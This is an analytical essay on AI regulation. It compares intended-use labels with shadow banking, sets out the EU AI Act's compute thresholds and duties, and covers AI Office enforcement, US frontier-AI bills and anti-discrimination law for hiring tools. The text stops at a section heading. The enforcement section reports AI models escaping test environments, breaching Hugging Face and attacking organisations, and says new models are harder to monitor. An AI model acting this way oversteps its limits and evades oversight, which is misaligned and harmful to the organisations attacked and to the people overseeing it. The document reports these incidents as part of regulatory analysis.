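An intended-use label changes only how a product is described, whereas shadow banking moves an activity to another entity. When the bank sold its loans to the conduit, a supervisor could in principle see the sale, the new owner and the bank's promise. When an AI provider adds a sentence about hiring to its terms, the same company keeps running the same assistant on the same servers. An authority knows which company to approach, but it has no transfer to examine and no second balance sheet to combine with the first.

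Goodhart's argument that effective rules drive customers to substitutes outside the boundary applies more directly to employers. If the high-risk duties make recruitment software more expensive, some employers may cancel it and use a general assistant they already pay for. Recruitment would then move from a tested product to an untested one, even if the assistant's provider had excluded that use in good faith. Regulators could look for this shift in sales of recruitment software and surveys of personnel departments, but only once the duties begin to affect prices.

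Banking also has fewer functions to watch, and money provides a common measure for them. For Tröger, the purpose of bank regulation is largely to protect the supply of credit from lenders who take too much risk because their funders do not charge them for it. A supervisor can study a bank or a fund by asking how much it has borrowed, when it must repay and who bears the losses. No similar set of figures describes what a chat assistant is doing. A regulator only has to identify the uses listed in Annex III, but it has to find them among requests for poems, recipes and computer code.

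Finance is less tidy than this contrast suggests. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of research, points out that it is far from clear which institutions should count as financial. Pessoa says that supervisors still need a clearer map of the connections between banks and non-banks. A loan or credit line missing from that map usually still appears in somebody's accounts, so a supervisor knows what kind of record to ask for. But when a recruiter asks an AI system to "compare these five documents", the purpose may not be recorded anywhere.

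Bank runs have no clear counterpart in harm to individual applicants. A run spreads from one creditor to the next and can harm people who never dealt with the failing firm, whereas an unfair ranking harms the applicant without causing other applicants to lose their jobs. The second half of Goodhart's argument, the sudden return to the protected side, also has no obvious AI equivalent, because employers do not rush back to regulated recruitment software when an assistant makes a mistake.

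The one way harm to applicants could become collective is if many employers use the same assistant. A person it underrates may then fail with all of them, and none of the employers would see the pattern. That would be a serious wrong and a reason to examine widely used systems more closely. But no event like the run of August 2007 would expose it, because a rejected applicant usually learns only that somebody else got the job.

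For this reason, *Howey* is a closer model for hiring than bank capital rules. Securities registration protects individual buyers who know less than the seller, whether or not the seller's failure would endanger the economy. The high-risk rules likewise protect people who cannot inspect the system that affects them. But the buyers in *Howey* had chosen to deal with the company and could read its offer. Job applicants have no contract with the assistant's provider, so they may not benefit from better information given to the provider's customers.

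### Which remedies AI regulators could use

All four remedies have some counterpart in AI regulation, but each depends on information that authorities do not routinely have.

| Financial remedy | Possible AI counterpart | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Functional reading | Classify an assistant by the service its provider offers in practice | Sales materials, templates, built-in functions and tests of the product |
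| Charge for links to outsiders | Place duties on providers that support a customer's listed use | Contracts, technical support and the amount of listed use |
| Designation | Supervise particular assistants or companies more closely | Number of people affected, dependence on the supplier and possible shared faults |
| Same rules for the same activity | Apply one set of duties to ranking applicants with any tool | Which employers use AI to rank applicants, and how much they rely on it |

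European law already partly supports a functional reading. The Commission's draft guidelines compare a provider's exclusion of a use with how it otherwise presents the system, and they treat linked components as one system if their joint output influences a decision. However, the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. A court could treat the product's functions as evidence of that intention, but it would have difficulty replacing intention with function.

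Tröger's method would produce an uncertain result for a general assistant. A supervisor would identify recruitment software as the traditional equivalent and ask the provider to show that its product does more than avoid the rules. The provider could easily do this by pointing to the writing and programming that most customers pay for, even though the assistant would still rank applicants. The method suits a transaction with one risk structure better than a product with thousands of uses.

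A test modelled on *Howey* would work better against the company that excludes hiring in its terms but advertises hiring templates, because customers would reasonably expect a hiring tool. It would do little about the company that consistently excludes hiring and sells its assistant for reports and spreadsheets. Few of Howey's buyers could have farmed their tiny plots alone, so the service contract showed what the company was really selling. An office assistant is useful without any hiring function, so its sale is much weaker evidence that the company is selling a hiring tool.

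A charge for links would work best where a provider does something specific for an employer, such as connecting the assistant to the employer's recruitment database, writing a prompt for ranking CVs or training the personnel staff. Like the bank that makes a promise to a conduit, a large provider that does this knowingly supports an activity outside the stricter rules. Schnurr's proposal to disregard some suppliers' exclusions follows similar reasoning.

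A regulatory charge is much harder to apply to an ordinary subscription, which has a price but no stated purpose. A badly designed charge could also make applicants less safe, because an employer that loses its provider's help can keep using the assistant anyway, whereas a conduit that loses its bank's promise may have to shrink. Regulators would need to make support for testing cheap and support for hidden hiring use expensive, even though the same engineer might provide both.

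Designation would let an authority concentrate on the few assistants whose faults could affect many people. To avoid FSOC's difficulties with MetLife, the authority would have to publish its criteria, follow them and explain the costs. It would also have to move faster than FSOC, which took 17 months from notice to final decision, long enough for an AI provider to replace the underlying model several times. A designation that named a company or a continuing service would therefore last longer than one that named a model version. The AI Act already imposes extra duties on providers of certain highly capable models, but an authority cannot tell from a model's capability how many employers use it to choose staff.

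For a job applicant, the most natural remedy is to apply the same rules to the same activity. She has the same interest in a fair ranking whether the employer used recruitment software, a chat assistant or a spreadsheet. But the objection from financial regulation applies here too, because the risk also depends on who does what. An employer can explain its criteria and have a person reconsider a rejection, but it cannot correct the model, so rules for ranking applicants would need different duties for employers and developers.

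Measuring the activity is also more intrusive for AI than for finance. Pessoa wants supervisors to collect data on credit lines, collateral and repo funding routinely, before a crisis makes the data urgent. A bank can report the size of a credit line without disclosing its customers' letters, but the provider of an AI assistant would have to analyse its customers' conversations to measure how they use it.

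## Rules triggered by what a model can do

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models because of what the models can do, and a provider cannot avoid these duties by declaring a narrow purpose. Lawmakers added them after finding that the intended-purpose test suited such models badly. BSA complains that the draft guidelines on high-risk systems amount to a capability test, but lawmakers openly chose such a test for general-purpose models. These duties could undermine the critic's fifth premise, that no other rule adequately covers the high-risk uses of a general assistant.

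### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition applies however the provider sells the model, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Act does not say how much generality is significant. The European Commission decided that it could not list the abilities a model must have, and its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test instead. The provider must have trained the model with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplications), and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Pinsent Masons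 reported that the draft threshold was ten times lower, at 10²². The Commission raised it because the small models behind the lower figure came from academics and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research.

The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. An unusually versatile model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose. A company that trains a general-purpose model and uses it only internally may also have these duties if that use affects people's rights in the Union, as choosing staff probably would.

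One kind of label that still matters is a clear exclusion of use in the EU. If a developer supplies a model with this exclusion to a company outside the EU, and the company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats the company, not the developer, as the model's provider. The company then takes on the provider's duties even though it did not control the model's training.

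Some general-purpose models also belong to a class with stricter rules, models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, which the provider may know before training begins. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence and comply while the Commission decides. The Commission says that safeguards don't justify an exception, because the provider still has a risk to manage.

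The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ operations if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the types of input and output, and the model's reach, such as its number of business users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

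### A worked estimate

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards.

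Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Line | Threshold | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 10²³, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | 63 times above |
| Presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 37% below |
| New provider after a modification | One-third of the original compute, here 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens |

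The model is therefore general-purpose, but the Act does not presume that it carries systemic risk. Training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have put it above the threshold for that presumption. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in compute estimates, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The last row of the table matters to companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a recruitment vendor fine-tunes this one on a million CVs of about 1,000 tokens each. That takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, one five-thousandth of the amount that would make the vendor a model provider. If the vendor sells the result for ranking applicants, it still has the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold at present. It chose the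 threshold to identify changes large enough to alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but far less training is enough to teach a model to prefer certain applicants.

A company that crosses the threshold need only document its own changes and new data, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the full systemic-risk duties. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ or of 10²³, depending on the original model's class.

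### Duties on model providers

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build products on the model information about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content
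- appoint a representative in the Union if it is based elsewhere.

The information for other companies must include the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy, but the stated tasks do not determine whether these duties apply. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

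The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures. Following it is voluntary, but a provider that declines has to show that its own measures are adequate and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for systemic-risk models. It specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

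- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a provider to define who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance on systemic risk, and to give those people enough money, staff and computing power.

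### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures, order a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office enforces the duties for the Commission. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

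The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. He had found the Office very cooperative before its powers took effect. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training content.

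By then the Office had more urgent cases. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

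The Commission's response grew firmer over the autumn. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there were, whether they had any effects in the EU and how each company has changed its safety practices. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

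On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes the main legal difficulty, which is that the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests.

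The Commission can point to its own guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with the first large training run and the provider must manage systemic risk throughout. That reading would cover internal tests of a model that the provider has released or later releases. It is weaker for a model that the provider never releases, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

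### What the duties do for a job applicant

Suppose the recruiter with 200 applications uses an assistant whose provider consistently excludes hiring from its intended uses. The assistant runs on a systemic-risk model, so the provider must meet all the duties the Act sets for models. None of those duties requires the provider to test whether the assistant ranks equally qualified applicants differently, or to correct the ranking if it does.

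The documentation duties come closest to addressing bias in hiring when a company builds recruitment software on the model. The company would learn the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. An employer with an ordinary subscription would not receive this information, because it builds nothing on the model. The technical documentation for the AI Office must also describe methods for detecting identifiable biases "where applicable". This description might help an investigator, but it would not show that the model treats applicants fairly.

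The systemic-risk duties might apply when a model ranks job applicants unfairly. The Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the European Commission, includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain". If thousands of employers used one model that gave lower scores to applicants with foreign names, the harm would be widespread. But a systemic risk must also be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can rank people unfairly. The AI Office could answer that employers delegate the task only because the best models are so capable. That argument is reasonable, but it would be easier to make about a documented pattern of discrimination than about one employer's shortlist.

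Discrimination in hiring is not among the code's four specified risks. A signatory could identify it as a further systemic risk, since the code directs providers to consider fundamental rights. But the provider makes that judgement first and has an incentive to find few risks.

Incident-reporting rules might also apply. The Act counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, and the Commission also applies this part of the definition to general-purpose models. If a fault in a systemic-risk model led an employer to discriminate unlawfully, the provider might have to report it, but would first have to learn how the employer had used the ranking. Anyone may complain to the AI Office about matters within its exclusive powers, as 高 notes, but few rejected applicants would know they had grounds.

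Designation would not fill the gap either. The Commission might designate a model partly because many businesses use it, but its provider would then have the same systemic-risk duties, with the same uncertainty about hiring. These duties protect the public from a model that helps someone attack a power grid, whatever its label, but they have almost no effect on the quality of a hiring shortlist. They therefore don't refute the critic's fifth premise.

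### A protein model outside the definition

Rules based on capability can also fail to cover a potentially dangerous model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for free. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's interface, which filters requests for safety.

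Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgments subjective and accept that getting materials and laboratory access would still be serious obstacles. They also cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger. The case for regulating ESM3 thus rests on a plausible risk, without evidence that anyone has used the model to cause harm.

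The text of the Act leaves some room to include ESM3 as a general-purpose model. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data. ESM3 meets that description and performs several tasks, although all of them are in biology. The criteria for designating systemic-risk models also mention biological sequences as a type of input or output.

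The Commission's guidelines leave little room to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model. ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, so it does not meet the condition about generating language, images or video. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. The Commission's power to designate models as posing systemic risk does not solve the problem, because it covers only models that are already general-purpose. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, a model could pose a systemic risk and still fall outside the duties because it is not general enough.

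Their figures raise a further difficulty. They state that the training of the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations on 771 billion tokens, which would put it well above the 10²³ line. The Commission's formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

The model would have had to process the same data about 15 times to reach 10²³. The higher figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10²³. If so, the version that anyone can download meets neither part of the indicative test. Removing the language condition would then bring in the large, access-controlled version but not the small, open one that worries Qureshi and colleagues most.

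They propose four remedies:

1. The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it.
2. It could revise the guidelines, for example by accepting models that perform many tasks within one field.
3. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can be designated for its risks even if it is not general-purpose.
4. The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or its planned legislation on biotechnology.

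Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and also want the Commission to revise the guidelines. That would be faster than an amendment, but the Commission would first have to abandon its own published reading. An amendment would address the problem more directly, because the danger of a protein model has little to do with whether it can also write essays. The amendment would also need a trigger other than 10²⁵ operations, since even the largest ESM3 model is far below that.

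### Capability that training compute misses

A language model can meet every other part of the definition but be trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The table assumes a teacher with 400 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion.

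| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 400bn × 15tn | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Using the teacher to write 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 400bn × 1tn | 8 × 10²³ |
| Training the student on that text | 6 × 8bn × 1tn | 4.8 × 10²² |

The teacher is well above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly adjusts the student's parameters, which leaves the student below it. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer must also count the compute used to generate the text, if the text is not public. This brings the student's total to about 8.5 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold. The teacher's own training never counts towards the student's total.

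The duties that apply to a distilled model may depend on who distills it. The Commission reads "model" broadly and treats a provider's later development work as part of the same model's lifecycle. The duties attached to a teacher model could therefore extend to a smaller version from the same company. They would be harder to apply to a competitor that trains its own student model on the teacher's answers, because the competitor has not modified the teacher.

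The count also excludes computing done when a model is used. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and a developer can let them try several approaches and keep the best. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes a million tokens of reasoning, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ extra operations. Its answer may be much better, but its official total stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴ because the Act counts only computing used to improve the model before deployment. A regulator that looked only at training compute would treat the model as equally capable whether it replied quickly or many copies of it worked on a problem for a week.

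The count also omits the exploratory research through which developers learn to train models more efficiently. As methods improve, a new model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may match an older one trained with more. Goodhart's boundary problem suggests that the duties will encourage developers to train capable models below the threshold, since a developer near it saves money by stopping at 9 × 10²⁴ operations or by distilling. The Commission can change the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts.

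### The case for counting operations

The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure at present. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that providers can calculate fairly easily. They can also estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

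*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, defends the use of compute on similar grounds. Providers already have to track it for other purposes, such as calculating energy consumption. Data volume is a worse guide because quality matters more, and benchmarks quickly lose their value as models reach the top scores. The submission still requests an optional capability-based alternative, which suggests that its supporters see compute as a temporary solution.

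A compute threshold is also harder to avoid than a rule based on intended purpose. A provider can remove hiring from its assistant's intended purpose by editing a few documents, but to stay below a compute threshold it must train the model differently, which costs money and may make the product worse. Distillation weakens this advantage but doesn't remove it, because someone must first train a capable teacher model.

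These points justify compute as a first filter, provided the Commission corrects the filter's mistakes. Providers have good reason to contest a classification that is too strict. But for models below the compute threshold, the Commission depends on its scientific panel and its own staff to notice capabilities that the compute figure doesn't reflect. It also depends on providers to report that figure honestly. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about compute and test results.

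## Rules triggered by the company, the decision or the observed use

A compute threshold applies to a model before anyone has used it. Lawmakers could instead impose duties on a company because of its size, on an employer or lender because of the decision it makes, or on a provider because of how people actually use its product. Under any of these rules, a provider would gain much less by excluding hiring in its terms than it does under Annex III.

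### The size of the developer

A rule triggered by the company, often called entity-based regulation, covers a firm because of some fact about the firm itself, such as its revenue or research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such facts should be the main trigger for rules on the most advanced AI.

They argue in part that thresholds for models go out of date. In late September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold.

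Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers aren't specific to any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They compare such a company to a bank, whose products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next, so it makes more sense to regulate medicines one by one.

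The sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The evidence would be accounts and budgets, which legislators without technical training can understand more easily than training methods. A company would also report regularly on everything it was developing, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

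A developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to look through such structures, and that an evasive reorganisation would be obvious with only five to ten firms at the American frontier. Disputes about what counts as spending are harder to settle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game thresholds if they are allowed to leave out repeated computations and discarded versions of a model. A spending test has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide whether to count a failed training run or a shared data centre.

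The rule could also miss dangerous models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously and admit they don't have a very good answer to risks from models behind the frontier.

The main problem for the rejected applicant is what the duties cover. A company trigger would apply to a large developer's assistant whatever its terms said about hiring, but Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind risks such as biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their developers. Lawmakers could add a duty to test how assistants rank job applicants, but a smaller vendor that licensed the same model could then sell the same ranking without the duty. This would recreate Goodhart's boundary problem between large and small firms. Ball's draft statute would leave uses, deployments and civil rights law to the states.

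### California's law and the federal bills

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines a company test with a model test. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. As the National Law Review explains, it becomes a "large" one if its gross revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenues count too, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving sales into a subsidiary.

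Most of the duties apply only to large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the approach very light-touch.

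According to ZwillGen, a law firm, the law still requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses. But this statement only informs the public. A developer has the same duties whether or not it lists hiring as an intended use.

In July 2026 six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with more tiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counted affiliates toward its thresholds. It defined a large developer as one with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months, and a very large developer as one with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion. An earlier draft covered fewer small developers, leaving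 out any that earned $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Suppose three companies could supply the recruiter's assistant:

- The giant trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $10 billion a year on AI development.
- The young laboratory trained one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $100 million last year. It has spent $2 billion on AI development in three years, including $900 million last year.
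- The reseller earns $10 billion a year from software, including an assistant built on a licensed model, and has trained no model of its own.

| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Young laboratory | Covered only if it plans to spend over $1 billion this year | Frontier developer with lighter duties | Large frontier developer |
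| Reseller | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The recruiter could get the same shortlist from all three. None of the three tests covers the reseller, although it is far richer than the laboratory, because they apply only to companies that develop models. The July bill also allowed the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds by rule. That power is useful if computing gets cheaper, but it would not help if small, inexpensive models became dangerous.

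*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
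- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally.

All three start from the advanced model or its developer rather than from a customer's decision to use an assistant for hiring. The SAFE draft comes closest to helping an applicant, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But a ranking that a recruiter asked for is hardly an unintended action, even if it is unfair.

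If this Congress does not pass the proposals, they would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the proposals' sponsors may have better prospects in the new Congress. Only SAFE has a Republican backer.

The July FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk but expressly preserved state rules for those who deploy and use AI. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Hiring would therefore remain largely subject to laws about the hiring decision itself.

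### The decision to hire or lend

A decision-based rule applies to anyone who makes a particular kind of decision about a person. Much of this law predates modern AI. In the running example, such a rule covers the employer, whatever tool the recruiter used.

EU equality directives forbid employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. If the assistant marks applicants down for career breaks, the employer could be liable to women who took time off to raise children, even if nobody mentioned sex in the prompt.

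The applicant must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a German company twice rejected a software developer, who then asked whom it had hired and why. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to give any could count in her favour. This helps an applicant who already suspects something, but one who doesn't know that an AI assistant ranked her is unlikely to ask.

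Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 similarly covers hiring practices that exclude one group disproportionately and that the employer cannot justify by the needs of the job. American agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests a problem. Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants are men and 80 are women, and the assistant picks four men and one woman:

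- Men's rate: 4 ÷ 120 = 3.3%
- Women's rate: 1 ÷ 80 = 1.25%, or 38% of the men's rate

The shortlist fails the four-fifths test badly. But if the recruiter had picked five names at random, she would have chosen one woman or none about a third of the time. A single vacancy therefore proves very little, and the rejected women cannot see the employer's other vacancies. Government investigators could, but an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though private claims remain possible.

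Anti-discrimination law sometimes applies to the company that supplies a tool. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, pursue a claim against the software company Workday on the theory that it had become employers' agent when they delegated screening to it. The judge decided only that the case could continue. The provider of a general assistant would have a stronger defence if its terms forbade use in hiring, because it would not have agreed to screen applicants.

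The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons. A bank that uses a chat assistant to score loan applications therefore has to find out why a rejected application scored low. The assistant may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced the score, so the Act gives banks a good reason to avoid tools they cannot examine. American employers have no general duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

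Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further for some automated decisions. It generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the assistant's ranking could be the decision if the recruiter just invites the top five. She could weaken that argument by reading a few of the other 195 applications. Without her notes or chat history, an applicant would struggle to show how little attention she gave them.

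### Colorado's chat exclusion and testing before use

These laws mostly work after someone has lost a job or a loan. Colorado tried to add checks beforehand with Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in May 2024. The law treated a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made or was a substantial factor in making a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, lending or housing. Most employers that used a high-risk system would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, notify applicants and offer an appeal.

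The 2024 text also listed technologies that were normally not high-risk, including systems that answer questions in natural language, if an acceptable-use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion ended if the technology became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer that ranked applicants with a chat assistant would therefore have been using a high-risk system despite the policy. Without this limit, the exclusion would resemble the loophole that critics see in the AI Act, especially since the policy did not have to mention hiring.

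That exclusion never took effect. The legislature first postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law concerns automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It appears to rely mainly on notices, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review instead of the earlier law's risk programmes and impact assessments. A provider can no longer rely on the 2024 list, so the new definitions determine how much a usage policy protects it. The critic's argument depends on whether those definitions are based on the recruiter's reliance on the ranking or on the terms she ignored.

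Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must tell candidates about the tool. But the city's rules cover only tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion or uses to overrule a human conclusion. A recruiter who says the tool's ranking was one factor among several may therefore fall outside the law. Her account of how she used the tool can affect whether the law applies, much as a provider's account of what the tool is for can.

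A broader definition would leave less room for such accounts but would cover many trivial uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs and services. They argue that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. They also expect such rules to discourage companies from experimenting with AI.

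Their objection applies to the definition more than to the trigger. Lawmakers could limit the duties to tools that score, rank or reject identified applicants, which would leave out the social media post and still cover the recruiter's shortlist. But the duties would then not cover an algorithm that shows a job advertisement mainly to men, which can exclude women before anyone applies.

Even a well-drafted decision rule leaves the employer responsible for a model it cannot correct.

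### Use observed after release

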